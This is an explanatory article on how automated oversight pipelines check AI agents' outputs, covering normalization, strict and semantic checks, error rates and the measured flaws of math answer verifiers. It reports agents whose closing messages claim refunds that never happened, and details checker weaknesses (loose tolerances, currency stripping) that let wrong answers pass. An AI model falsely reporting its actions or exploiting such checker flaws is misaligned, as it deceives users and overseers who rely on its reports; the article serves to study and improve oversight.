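# Exact matching and semantic interpretation in automated oversight of AI agents

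## What does an automated oversight pipeline compare, and how can it err?

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a database, a browser or a payment system. Agents produce more output than people can read, so developers have other programs check most of it. An oversight pipeline is a chain of automatic steps that checks an agent's output and then accepts it, rejects it or escalates it to a person. The pipeline can compare the output with a stored answer (the reference answer), a written rule, the state of a database or the output of another agent.

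Suppose a shop's agent has refunded a customer 1200 dollars and must report the amount, and the reference answer is 1200. The agent might write "$1,200.00", "1200 USD" or "about twelve hundred". A human reader would accept the first two but might hesitate over the third, since "about" could also describe a refund of 1,187 dollars.

### From output to verdict

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audits programs that check mathematical answers. In Xin's description, such a program extracts a piece of text, normalizes it, compares it with the reference and then makes a decision.

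A pipeline can err before it compares anything, when it extracts the answer from the surrounding text. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, takes the last number in the agent's final-answer section, using a search pattern for a run of digits with an optional decimal part. The pattern finds 1200 in "1200 USD" but nothing in "about twelve hundred". In "$1,200.00" the comma splits the number and the last match is 200.00, so code that followed the printed pattern would pass the wrong amount to the comparison. EffGen does remove commas, but its description puts that step after extraction. Other pipelines, such as the one in *Rank4Gen* (2026), a study of document selection for question answering, avoid the problem by telling the model to write "Answer:" and taking whatever follows the last such marker.

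Normalization rewrites the extracted text into a canonical form, a standard form that all outputs that count as equivalent should share. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts the scoring code for GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. For numbers, that code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, then tries to convert the rest to a number and returns infinity if that fails. A pipeline that used this normalizer and then tested for equality would treat the three reports as follows.

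| Step | "$1,200.00" | "1200 USD" | "about twelve hundred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the text after "Answer:" | $1,200.00 | 1200 USD | about twelve hundred |
| Normalize to a number | 1200.0 | infinity | infinity |
| Compare with 1200 | equal | unequal | unequal |
| Decide | accept | reject | reject |

The second rejection is clearly a mistake. The third may be one too, depending on whether the task requires the exact sum. A bookkeeper needs it, but a customer in a chat may not.

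An engineer could make "1200 USD" match by adding "USD" to the list of deletions, or by giving the normalizer a table of equivalent names. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of false answers by language models, takes the second approach for names of people and places, accepting any alias recorded in the public database Wikidata. But each deletion also discards information. According to *Standard Scorers*, numeric matching in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, strips dollar, euro and pound signs alike, so a report of "€1,200" would match a refund of 1200 dollars. The text normalization in Rank4Gen, a convention from the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, removes all punctuation, which turns both "$1,200.00" and "$120,000" into "120000".

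A comparison may tolerate small differences. One of the checkers in Xin's audit accepts a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, which allows 12 cents on a refund of 1,200 dollars and 12 dollars on a refund of 120,000. The reference answer can also be wrong. If someone had stored 1,250 for the 1,200-dollar refund, a flawless comparison would reject every correct report.

### The range of checks

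The comparison step admits many methods. The table orders them roughly by how much they read into the output.

| Check | How it works | On the refund reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identical characters | A program compares two strings character by character. | Rejects all three against "1200" |
| Normalized string | Fixed rules first remove differences such as case, spaces and punctuation. | Depends on the rules, as above |
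| Parsed structure | A parser turns the output into named fields, and the check compares the fields. | Accepts a report with amount 1200 and currency USD, in any order |
| Numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra | The check converts both answers to numbers and allows a small difference, or tests with an algebra program whether two expressions are equal. | Accepts 1200.00; needs extra rules for words |
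| Executed behaviour | The check runs the output, or inspects the state the agent left behind. | Ignores the wording and looks for the refund |
| Embedding similarity | A learned model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the check accepts texts whose lists are close enough. | Depends on the threshold |
| Entailment model | A learned model estimates whether one statement follows from another; equivalence requires this in both directions. | "About twelve hundred" follows from "1200 USD", but not the reverse |
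| LLM judge with a reference answer | A language model reads the question, the reference and the output, and gives a verdict. | Can accept all three, or object to "about" |
| LLM judge with only a rubric | A language model reads the output against written criteria, with no stored answer. | Can judge clarity, but needs other evidence for the amount |

The first five are strict checks, whose verdict follows from rules written in advance. The other four are semantic checks, whose verdict depends on how a learned model interprets meaning. Exact matching is only the narrowest kind of strict check. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, notes that two records in JSON, a common text format for structured data, can be equivalent even if their fields are in a different order. He would parse both and compare the required fields.

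A strict check can also accept wrong answers. For short text answers, EffGen falls back on accepting any string within two single-character edits of the reference, so "1300" passes when the reference is "1200".

Many pipelines combine exact matching with semantic interpretation. Inspect's *Model Graded* describes a default LLM judge that ends its answer with "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", after which a fixed search pattern extracts the letter. A hybrid check starts with a strict check and sends only some outputs, usually the rejected ones, to a semantic check.

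Checks of executed behaviour examine what the agent did, while the other methods usually read the agent's report, which can be perfectly worded and still false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and labels 616 of them as cases where the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not happened. In one example, the agent announces a refund of 686 dollars that does not appear in the database, and a string comparison on the amount would pass that report.

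### Four jobs for the same machinery

The most familiar use of automated oversight is grading evaluations, where the verdicts add up to a score for the agent. Grading errors distort what developers believe about a model. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive program around it.

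A check can also supply the reward in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the three refund reports form one group and the checker in the first table scores them, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1/3 and the standard deviation about 0.47, so "$1,200.00" gets +1.41, while "1200 USD" and "about twelve hundred" each get −0.71. Training therefore pushes the model away from both of these responses equally.

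The third job is blocking an action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a pipeline for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and a language model judges riskier ones, such as shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began running this way by default in August 2026. For the refund agent, a rule might block the payment call for any refund over 100 dollars, whatever the agent later writes about it.

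Finally, a check can test whether several agents agree with each other, without using a reference answer. The system in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) can hold an answer back until it, or an equivalent one, has appeared in a set number of consecutive rounds. It tests equivalence by exact match, embeddings or an LLM judge. If three agents each wrote one of the refund reports, exact match would find three different answers and no majority. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) groups outputs by embedding to avoid this problem, and the paper states that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" fall into the same group. Under the judge prompt in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), abbreviations and spelling variants count as agreement, but a different number does not.

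### Counting the errors

In all four jobs, a check can give a wrong result in two ways. It can reject a correct or permitted output (a false rejection) or pass a wrong or forbidden one (a false acceptance). Suppose a check crashes or times out on 50 of 1,000 refund reports. The remaining 950 might divide like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
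| Correct report | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Wrong report | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 685 | 265 | 950 |

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct reports that the check rejects, here 75 of 750, or 10%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong reports that it accepts, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted reports that are correct, here 675 of 685, or 98.5%. Recall is the share of correct reports that the check accepts, here 90%, and it equals one minus the false-rejection rate.

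Precision depends heavily on how often the agent is right. If both error rates stay the same but only 50 of the 950 reports are correct, as might happen on a very hard task, the check accepts 45 correct reports and 45 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 50%.

The Youden index, J, does not depend on the agent's success rate. It equals one minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate, in this case 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. A perfect check has J = 1, while a check that accepts everything or rejects everything has J = 0 because it does not separate right from wrong. If J is negative, the check accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi explain why the index matters for training. Correct reports earn an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.05. After the algorithm subtracts the group average, the remaining learning signal is proportional to the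 difference between these two rewards, which is J.

That result assumes that errors depend only on whether the output is correct, but real errors often depend on something else. A systematic error recurs whenever the output has a particular property, such as a certain format. If all 75 false rejections above were reports of the form "1200 USD", an agent that always wrote that way would have every correct report rejected, while an agent that always wrote "$1,200.00" would have none rejected, so the 10% average would not apply to either agent.

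Coverage is the share of inputs on which the check returns any verdict, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Xin warns against leaving it out, because a checking program that crashes on every wrong answer in a category would then appear to have a false-acceptance rate of zero, as if it had correctly rejected them all. Tools handle missing verdicts differently. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* excludes them from the average. If four samples produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable judge verdict, the accuracy is 0.5, based on the first two samples. OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a service that the company is now phasing out, assigns a grade of 0 when custom grading code fails. A crash on a correct answer therefore lowers coverage in Inspect but counts as a false rejection at OpenAI.

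The word "positive" has two meanings in published error rates, so anyone comparing the rates has to check which one applies. In papers on answer verifiers, a positive is an accepted answer, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Gupta and Joshi use the word this way, as does *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026). In papers on monitors, a positive is an alarm, and a false positive is a harmless action that the monitor stopped. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a system for restraining agents, and Anthropic's account of auto mode both use this second meaning.

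| | Papers on answer verifiers | Papers on monitors |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | false negative | false positive |
| False acceptance | false positive | false negative |

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses "positive" in two senses. Its "false-positive rate" measures false alarms, so a positive there is behaviour flagged as unsafe. But its method treats safe behaviour as the positive class, so each false alarm is a hidden positive.

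The meanings of precision and recall also depend on whether a check is treated as a monitor or a verifier. A monitor's recall is the share of bad outputs that it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. The check in the refund table has 95% recall (190 of 200) and 72% precision (190 of 265) as a monitor, but 90% recall and 98.5% precision as a verifier. J is 0.85 in both cases, because swapping the two error rates leaves their sum unchanged.

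## At what point does a check start to interpret meaning?

Someone must decide which outputs are correct, including doubtful ones such as "about twelve hundred", before an error rate can be measured. An exact definition of "the same answer" helps show where fixed rules are no longer enough to decide such cases and a model interprets them instead.

### Sameness as a function

Suppose a function c turns each output into its canonical form. Two outputs x and y are then equivalent exactly when c(x) = c(y). MathLive's *Canonical Form*, a documentation page for mathematical software, gives the example of "1 − x", "−x + 1" and "1 + (−x)", which all represent the same object. An engineer who defines c before any output arrives has built the purest kind of strict check.

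Such a check inherits three properties from ordinary equality. Every output matches itself (reflexivity). If x matches y, then y matches x (symmetry). If x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z (transitivity). These properties make the check an equivalence relation, which sorts all possible outputs into separate classes, each labeled by its canonical form.

The classes can still be wrong. For example, the GAIA normalizer turns both "1200 USD" and "900 USD" into infinity, so a pipeline that used it to test for agreement would count two agents that gave these answers as agreeing.

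*A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2009) works out what "equal" means when a computer marks mathematics homework. The paper adds a condition to equivalence relations, which is that replacing part of an expression with an equivalent part must leave the whole expression equivalent. An equivalence relation that meets this condition is called a congruence. Some harmless-looking rules fail in use because they don't meet it. Lower-casing gives an equivalence relation on file names, but on a Linux computer "Report.txt" and "report.txt" can be different files, so "delete Report.txt" and "delete report.txt" can be different actions.

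### Why "close enough" behaves differently

Matching within a numeric tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 12 cents, 1200.00 matches 1200.10, and 1200.10 matches 1200.20, but 1200.00 does not match 1200.20. Similarity thresholds have the same defect. Programs often measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If the embeddings of three texts lie in one plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, neighbouring texts have a similarity of 0.94 and the outer two have a similarity of 0.77. With a threshold of 0.9, the middle text matches both of the others, but they do not match each other.

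A numerical tolerance does little harm when a check compares each output with one reference answer. If the reference is 1200.00 and the tolerance is 0.12, the check accepts any value from 1199.88 to 1200.12. The check is still strict because it applies a fixed rule, although it can accept wrong answers. When a check compares outputs with each other, the result can depend on how the program groups them. If three agents report 1200.00, 1200.10 and 1200.20, a program that groups answers around the middle one counts all three as agreeing, while a program that starts from the lowest counts only the first two.

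Rounding restores transitivity, but it separates some amounts that are close together and matches others that are farther apart. If the check rounds to whole dollars, 1200.49 no longer matches 1200.51, which is two cents away, but it does match 1199.51, which is 98 cents away. No form of rounding can match every pair of close amounts without matching all amounts. For example, if a function gives the same result for any two whole numbers that differ by less than 4, it must give the same result for 0 and 1, for 1 and 2, and so on, and therefore for all whole numbers.

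In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs to the same specification, and a voting program compares the results to make the software more reliable. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) proved that correct programs can produce completely different outputs, causing the vote to fail.

Suppose a customer returns three items priced at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 dollars, and company policy sends any refund over 0.60 dollars to a manager. Computers usually store such fractions with a tiny error. A program that adds the first two prices and then the third gets 0.6000000000000001 and sends the refund to a manager. A program that adds the last two first gets 0.6 and pays immediately. Both follow the policy as written. A numerical tolerance on the final outputs cannot make them match, because one is a payment and the other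 is a request for approval.

Counting in whole cents easily solves the problem here, but sensor measurements have no similar fix. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, describes three programs that each compare a computed value with a constant. The value is below the constant in two programs and above it in the third, so the third takes a different path. The other two then diverge in the same way when they compare another value with a second constant. All three results may be acceptable even though no two agree. Treating nearly equal numbers as equal does not help, because the same problem occurs at the edge of the tolerance.

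How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. An aircraft's programs may disagree about the flight mode when the height is close to a limit, but they agree again after later height readings. If one program permanently marks a sensor as failed, the programs may disagree indefinitely. For temporary disagreements, the chapter describes a confidence signal, with which each program reports when a value was too close to a limit so that the voter ignores its result. This leaves fewer programs to catch a real fault. An oversight pipeline could similarly escalate any output that falls near a threshold.

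The problem matters again now that language models write the competing programs. According to The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a classic N-version experiment with programs from various models.

### Deterministic, stated in advance, free of judgment

In practice, a check can have some of the following three properties without the others, although people often treat them as one. A check is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Its criterion is stated in advance if a reader can find out beforehand what the check will accept. It would be free of judgment if nobody had to decide what matters in an output.

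| Check | Same verdict every time? | Can a reader tell beforehand what it accepts? | Where the judgment lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-case both strings and compare | Yes | Yes | An engineer decided that case carries no meaning |
| Compare two formulas at random points | Not always | Yes, apart from the luck of the draw | An engineer decided how many points are enough |
| Embedding similarity above 0.9 | Yes, if the model and software stay the same | No, only the number 0.9 | The model learned which texts to place close together, and an engineer chose the threshold |
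| LLM judge with randomly sampled wording | Not always | No, only the instructions | The model reads each case afresh |

The random-point check follows a plain rule, but its verdict depends on chance. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and at 1, so a program that drew only those points would treat them as equal. The embedding check's verdicts depend on what a model has learned about language, not on chance.

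Lower-casing satisfies the first two properties but not the third. The engineer's judgment is usually sound for city names but wrong for passwords. "Secret" and "secret" are different passwords, so a check that lower-cased them would let people in with the wrong one.

Even in algebra, someone has to choose which kind of sameness a task requires. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, the manual for a system that marks mathematics, lists seven tests, roughly from most to least restrictive. The strictest checks whether two expressions have identical structure. A looser one allows terms in a different order, another checks for algebraic equality, and another accepts different letters for the variables. If an agent reports a refund of "1000 + 200" and the expected answer is 1200, it passes the test for algebraic equality but fails the one that allows only reordering. Either verdict could be right,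 depending on whether the task was to find the amount or to state it as a single number.

Bradford and colleagues turn this choice into a marking scheme. In their example, a student is asked to differentiate sin² 2x, and the expected answer is 4 sin 2x cos 2x. A teacher sorts the rules of algebra into three groups: rules that hardly change an expression, such as reordering; rules for tidying up, such as collecting terms; and the rules of differentiation the student was supposed to apply. The program then looks for the smallest set of rules that connects the student's answer with the teacher's. If reordering is enough, the student gets full marks. If the program also has to tidy up, the mark is 0.8. If it has to differentiate, the student has only restated the question and gets nothing, even though the answer is mathematically equal to the right one.

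The scheme also rejects the correct answer 2 sin 4x until someone adds a rule that connects sin x cos x with sin 2x. The teacher must then decide whether students should lose marks for using that rule, and that decision may change during a single course.

### What no program can decide

Even after someone has chosen the relation, a program may still be unable to compute it. For some systems of rules, the computation is straightforward. *Equational Logic*, a chapter of lecture notes, covers convergent sets of equations, for which rewriting a term always ends and gives the same final form whatever the order of the steps. Two terms are then equal exactly when their final forms are identical, and if the set is also finite, a program can always determine whether they are equal. Ordinary polynomials are also easy to check, because a program can expand the brackets, collect the terms, put them in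 a fixed order and compare the results.

To test algebraic equality, STACK subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This method fails to establish that ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) equals 2, an example from the sixteenth-century mathematician Cardano. The manual advises adding a numerical test in such cases.

Better software would help with Cardano's number, but no software can handle every case. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression equals zero everywhere, if the expressions may combine a variable, the rational numbers and a few constants such as π with the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Therefore no program can compute a canonical form for all these expressions. If a program could compute a canonical form c(f) for every expression f, it could decide whether f equals zero everywhere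 by comparing c(f) with c(0).

The sine function causes much of the difficulty. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, an expression can encode a question about whole-number solutions of an equation, and no algorithm can answer all such questions. Laczkovich's *Elementary functions* considers the related problem of whether a function is zero anywhere. This is undecidable even for functions built by adding and multiplying whole numbers, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x·sin xⁿ). But if cos xⁿ replaces the nested sine, an algorithm can decide whether the function has a zero in a given interval, provided that Schanuel's conjecture, an assumption from number theory, is true.

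Bradford and colleagues think such cases rarely matter in marking, since an examiner can forbid the notation that produces them. They imagine a troublesome pupil who, asked to expand (x + 1)², writes the coefficient of x as the largest n for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. That number is 2, so the answer is correct, but the marker needs Fermat's Last Theorem to confirm it.

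Programs raise the same difficulty. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, for any program P, a developer can write a new program that first runs P and then issues the correct refund. The new program issues the refund only if P finishes, so a perfect checker of refund programs would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. A developer can still test a program on selected inputs or require a proof that one particular program meets a formal specification, although the specification may not capture what the developer meant.

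Neither theorem gives semantic checks an advantage. An LLM judge runs on a computer, so it is an algorithm and has the same limits. It may produce a good guess where a rule returns no answer, but so may a numerical test. The better reason to use a model is that the correct verdict often depends on information missing from the two strings being compared.

### When the strings are not enough

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of equivalent answers that hand-written rules can miss: "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and 0.5π and 90° in geometry. The two examples look alike but need different amounts of context.

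A rule can compare "3 hours" with "180 minutes" by using a conversion table to turn both into 10,800 seconds. The rule is correct whatever the question was, unless the question required an answer in minutes. Other units of time are harder to compare. Deadlines of "one day" and "24 hours" differ by an hour when the clocks change, and "one month" equals "30 days" only in some contracts and months. An engineer can write rules for these cases too, but the rules need a date or a contract as well as the two answers.

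Whether 0.5π matches 90° depends on the question. If the question asks for an angle, 0.5π is in radians and equals 90°. If it asks for the area of half a circle of radius 1, 0.5π is correct and 90° makes no sense. No function of the answer alone can handle both questions. The check needs a separate function c_q for each type of question q, so that answers x and y are equivalent exactly when c_q(x) = c_q(y). If the task's author labels the reference answer "angle", the check can remain strict. Interpretation begins when nobody adds the label and something has to read the question to work out what it asks for.

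Even a simple rule for matching user names can depend on assumptions about the data. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on investigations of cyberattacks against a fictional company. In one case the reference answer was the account name "dp5hn", and the LLM judge accepted the email address dp5hn@vnevado.alpineskihouse.co. A strict check could reach the same verdict by deleting everything from the @ sign onwards. But the company's data include addresses at more than one domain, and if two people had the name "dp5hn" at different domains, the rule would confuse them. The address also identifies the account name, while the name alone does not identify the address, so "contains the right answer" is not an equivalence relation.

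Wu and colleagues also had to decide whether to accept an answer that named two IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) when only one was right. The security experts they consulted chose to accept such answers because narrowing a search to two addresses helps an investigator. That is a judgment about usefulness, and it sets no clear limit on how many addresses an answer can list. A rule that accepted any answer containing the right address would also accept a list of two hundred addresses.

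Wu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 163 results by hand and found no errors by the judge. Of these results, 132 contained a submitted answer, and 76 of those answers were wrong. The judge accepted none of the wrong answers, but with a sample this small, its true false acceptance rate could still be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level. Wu and colleagues give the shortness of the agents' answers as a main reason for the judge's accuracy.

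### Does every check interpret?

One could object that all checks interpret meaning and differ only in degree, and there is good support for this. Xin describes every step of an answer checker as a design decision. Even comparing characters requires one, because a computer can store "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look identical on a screen. The strictest test in STACK depends on how the algebra software stores expressions internally, and the manual recommends testing explicit mathematical properties instead.

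A check must be more than fixed in advance to count as strict. An embedding model with a fixed threshold and an LLM judge that always picks the most probable next word are both functions chosen before the outputs arrive, but neither is a strict check.

The objection is right that strict checks involve judgment, but it leaves open who made the judgment, when, and whether anyone can inspect it. For example, people wrote Inspect's rule for stripping currency signs before any agent had reported a refund. Anyone who reads the rule can tell, without running the software, that it will treat euro and dollar amounts as the same. An engineer who removes the euro sign from the rule also knows which verdicts can change.

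Suppose an embedding model gives "refund issued" and "refund pending" a similarity of 0.93, and the check counts any score above 0.9 as a match. A person chose the threshold, but nobody decided that these two phrases mean the same thing. Their score is a product of the model's training, and in practice an engineer discovers it only by running the model on the pair. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would correct this error, but it would also change the result for other pairs that nobody has looked at.

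Some strict checks are easier to inspect than others. Bradford and colleagues asked which rules define equality in algebra software and found no full answer for most systems. For Maple, a widely used system, they reconstructed eleven rules that cover one limited class of expressions. A table with millions of aliases for people and places is also hard to review as a whole, but a reader can look up a single entry to see why two names match. A strict check that is too large to read loses much of its advantage over a learned model, because users can learn how either one behaves only by testing it.

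People can dispute rules they can read. Xin's audit includes a table of the kinds of answer each checker is claimed to handle, so that a checker is not counted as defective for failing at a task outside those claims, such as extracting an answer from surrounding text. Xin calls these assignments a judgment call and publishes them so that others can contest them. Even if the developer of an embedding model publishes its weights, a critic will not find a line in them that equates "issued" with "pending".

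## How often do strict answer checks reject correct answers, and why?

Measured false-rejection rates for strict answer checks range from almost zero to about 65%, depending on the checking program, the kind of answer and the model that wrote it. Many of the rejections come from small formatting differences, such as a full stop after a fraction, and have little to do with difficult mathematics.

### Rewriting the reference answer

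To count false rejections, researchers usually ask people or a stronger model to label which answers are correct, but those labels can be wrong. Xin avoids labels by using a program to rewrite the reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a line break at the end. A checker then compares each of these "certified-equivalent" rewrites with the original, and any rejection must be a mistake. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, test for false acceptances, because the checker should reject all of them.

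Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers. Almost 3,000 came from public collections of mathematics problems. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers are settings of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library that compares mathematical answers. One setting looks for formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics, and the other looks for plain expressions.

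| Checker | Equivalent pairs | Pairs with a verdict | Accepted, of all pairs | Accepted, of pairs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Cascade: exact string, then numeric tolerance, then algebra software | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

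The number of pairs varies because Xin scores each checker only on the kinds of answer within its stated purpose. Without the generated answers, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%.

The cascade never rejected a correct answer, but it failed to parse 12.7% of the pairs, including every set and every unreduced fraction. The string normalizer always returned a result, but it rejected 25% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals and 35% of the rewrites with square roots. An engineer would have to fix the parser in the cascade and the comparison rules in the normalizer, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

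The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs, but 8,313 of the 31,266 fall outside the stated purpose of the plain-expression setting. Xin's rejection rates for each category imply that the settings disagree on about 36% of the remaining pairs. Papers that report benchmark scores rarely name the setting, so two teams can use the same library on the same answers and publish different results.

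Some differences are even larger, although Xin does not count them as errors. The LaTeX setting accepted all 326 answers in scientific notation, while the plain-expression setting and the string normalizer accepted none. Acceptance of answers inside a LaTeX box, which models commonly use to mark a final result, ranged from 0% to 75%.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain-expression setting. Both settings accept ½ written in LaTeX but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that simple text cleaning would remove most of the errors. An earlier Hugging Face guide reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to LaTeX parsing.

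The 93.0% partly reflects how Xin built the test. Half of the pairs (15,704 of 31,266) are rewrites of whitespace and punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejects 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. The sets add few failures to the total only because there are just 634 of them, and they would add far more for a model that often answers with sets. Xin notes that the types of rewrite are not equally common in real outputs. The audit therefore shows which forms fail, but it can't be used to predict how many of a particular model's correct answers the check would reject.

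### Why a relative tolerance accepts off-by-one answers

The cascade accepted every correct answer it could parse, but it also accepted some wrong ones because of its relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand.

Let N be a positive reference answer and x the agent's answer. The check accepts x if |x − N| ≤ N/10,000. If x is off by one, then |x − N| = 1, so the check accepts x exactly when N ≥ 10,000.

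| Reference answer | Allowed difference | Verdict on the reference plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.12 | reject |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | reject |
| 10,000 | 1 | accept |
| 120,000 | 12 | accept, along with 23 other wrong whole numbers |

Xin's measurements match the formula exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was at or above it. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's average false-acceptance rate of 16.0% combines a rate of 0% for the smaller references with 100% for the larger ones, so a test set with only small numbers would have given a rate of zero.

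Engineers add such a tolerance so that 0.33333 can match 1/3. They could keep it for decimals and require exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number. That rule would suit a count of items or a refund in cents, but not a rounded distance of 120,000 kilometres. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would also stop the off-by-one errors, but it would accept 0.004 when the reference is 0.001.

### Answers that models write themselves

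Huang and colleagues tested strict checkers on language models' answers to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 8,000 answers as right or wrong. Two people then labelled 1,000 answers, including some from general science, and agreed with GPT-4o with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the recall (the share of correct answers accepted) of three checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model.

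| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math, which parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify, which parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based checkers matches only VERL, the simplest of the three in the table. The two that parse LaTeX reject 7% or 8% of correct mathematical answers on average, about half as many as VERL. All three do worse on Skywork-OR1, a more challenging collection, and much worse on general science, which includes physics and finance. Even the best checker rejects 42% of the correct answers to the science problems.

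Precision was about 99% or higher in mathematics and at least 98% in science, so an accepted answer was almost always right.

One rejected answer gives the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon cross. The reference answer is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four of the polygon's n corners, and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The two are equal, but a program can confirm this only if its code defines C.

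Recall also fell as the answering models became stronger. Math-Verify's average recall was 0.92 for the two reasoning models in the study, lower than for the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, whose answers are harder to compare. If they are right, recall could fall even when strong models format their answers as well as weaker ones do.

Graduate-level formulas are even harder to check. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) took 100 answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, had accepted. Two people labelled each answer. On the 168 answers where they agreed, Math-Verify was right 5.95% of the time and o3 94.05%.

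The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify rejected 70 of the 75 correct answers and accepted 88 of the 93 wrong ones. A strict check can therefore have near-perfect precision on short answers and still accept a wrong matrix or piecewise function. The sample contains only answers on which the two checkers disagreed, though, so it can't be used to estimate either checker's overall error rate, and it leaves out every case where both made the same mistake.

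The rejected formulas often look almost identical to the reference answers to a human reader. In one pair, the reference is −4ni, with an upright letter i, and the model wrote −4in. In another, the model used m where the reference used n to number the factors of a product, and the reference also contained the words "The generating function is". A few more matching rules would handle each of these cases, but other formulas may need different rules.

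### Whose correct answers does a check reject?

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a 2023 post about the company's public ranking of open models, describes an early case of failed normalization. Hugging Face had added DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. The vast majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, and even models that did well on other tests often scored that low.

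One cause was the order of the normalization steps. Suppose the reference answer is 10, and the model writes "10", then a line break, then "Passage:" and more text.

1. The program splits the text at spaces and hyphens. A line break is neither, so "10" and "Passage:" stay together as one piece.
2. It removes punctuation.
3. It rewrites every piece that is a number in decimal form. The reference becomes "10.0", but the combined piece is not a number and stays as it is.
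4. A later step separates the pieces at the line break, which leaves "10".
5. The program compares words and finds no match between "10" and "10.0".

The second cause was a rule that ended each answer at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 became 12, and none of the five models that the engineers examined closely got any decimal answer right. The rule also penalized good models for extra words, because they copied the format of the examples in the prompt and wrote a plausible next question after answering.

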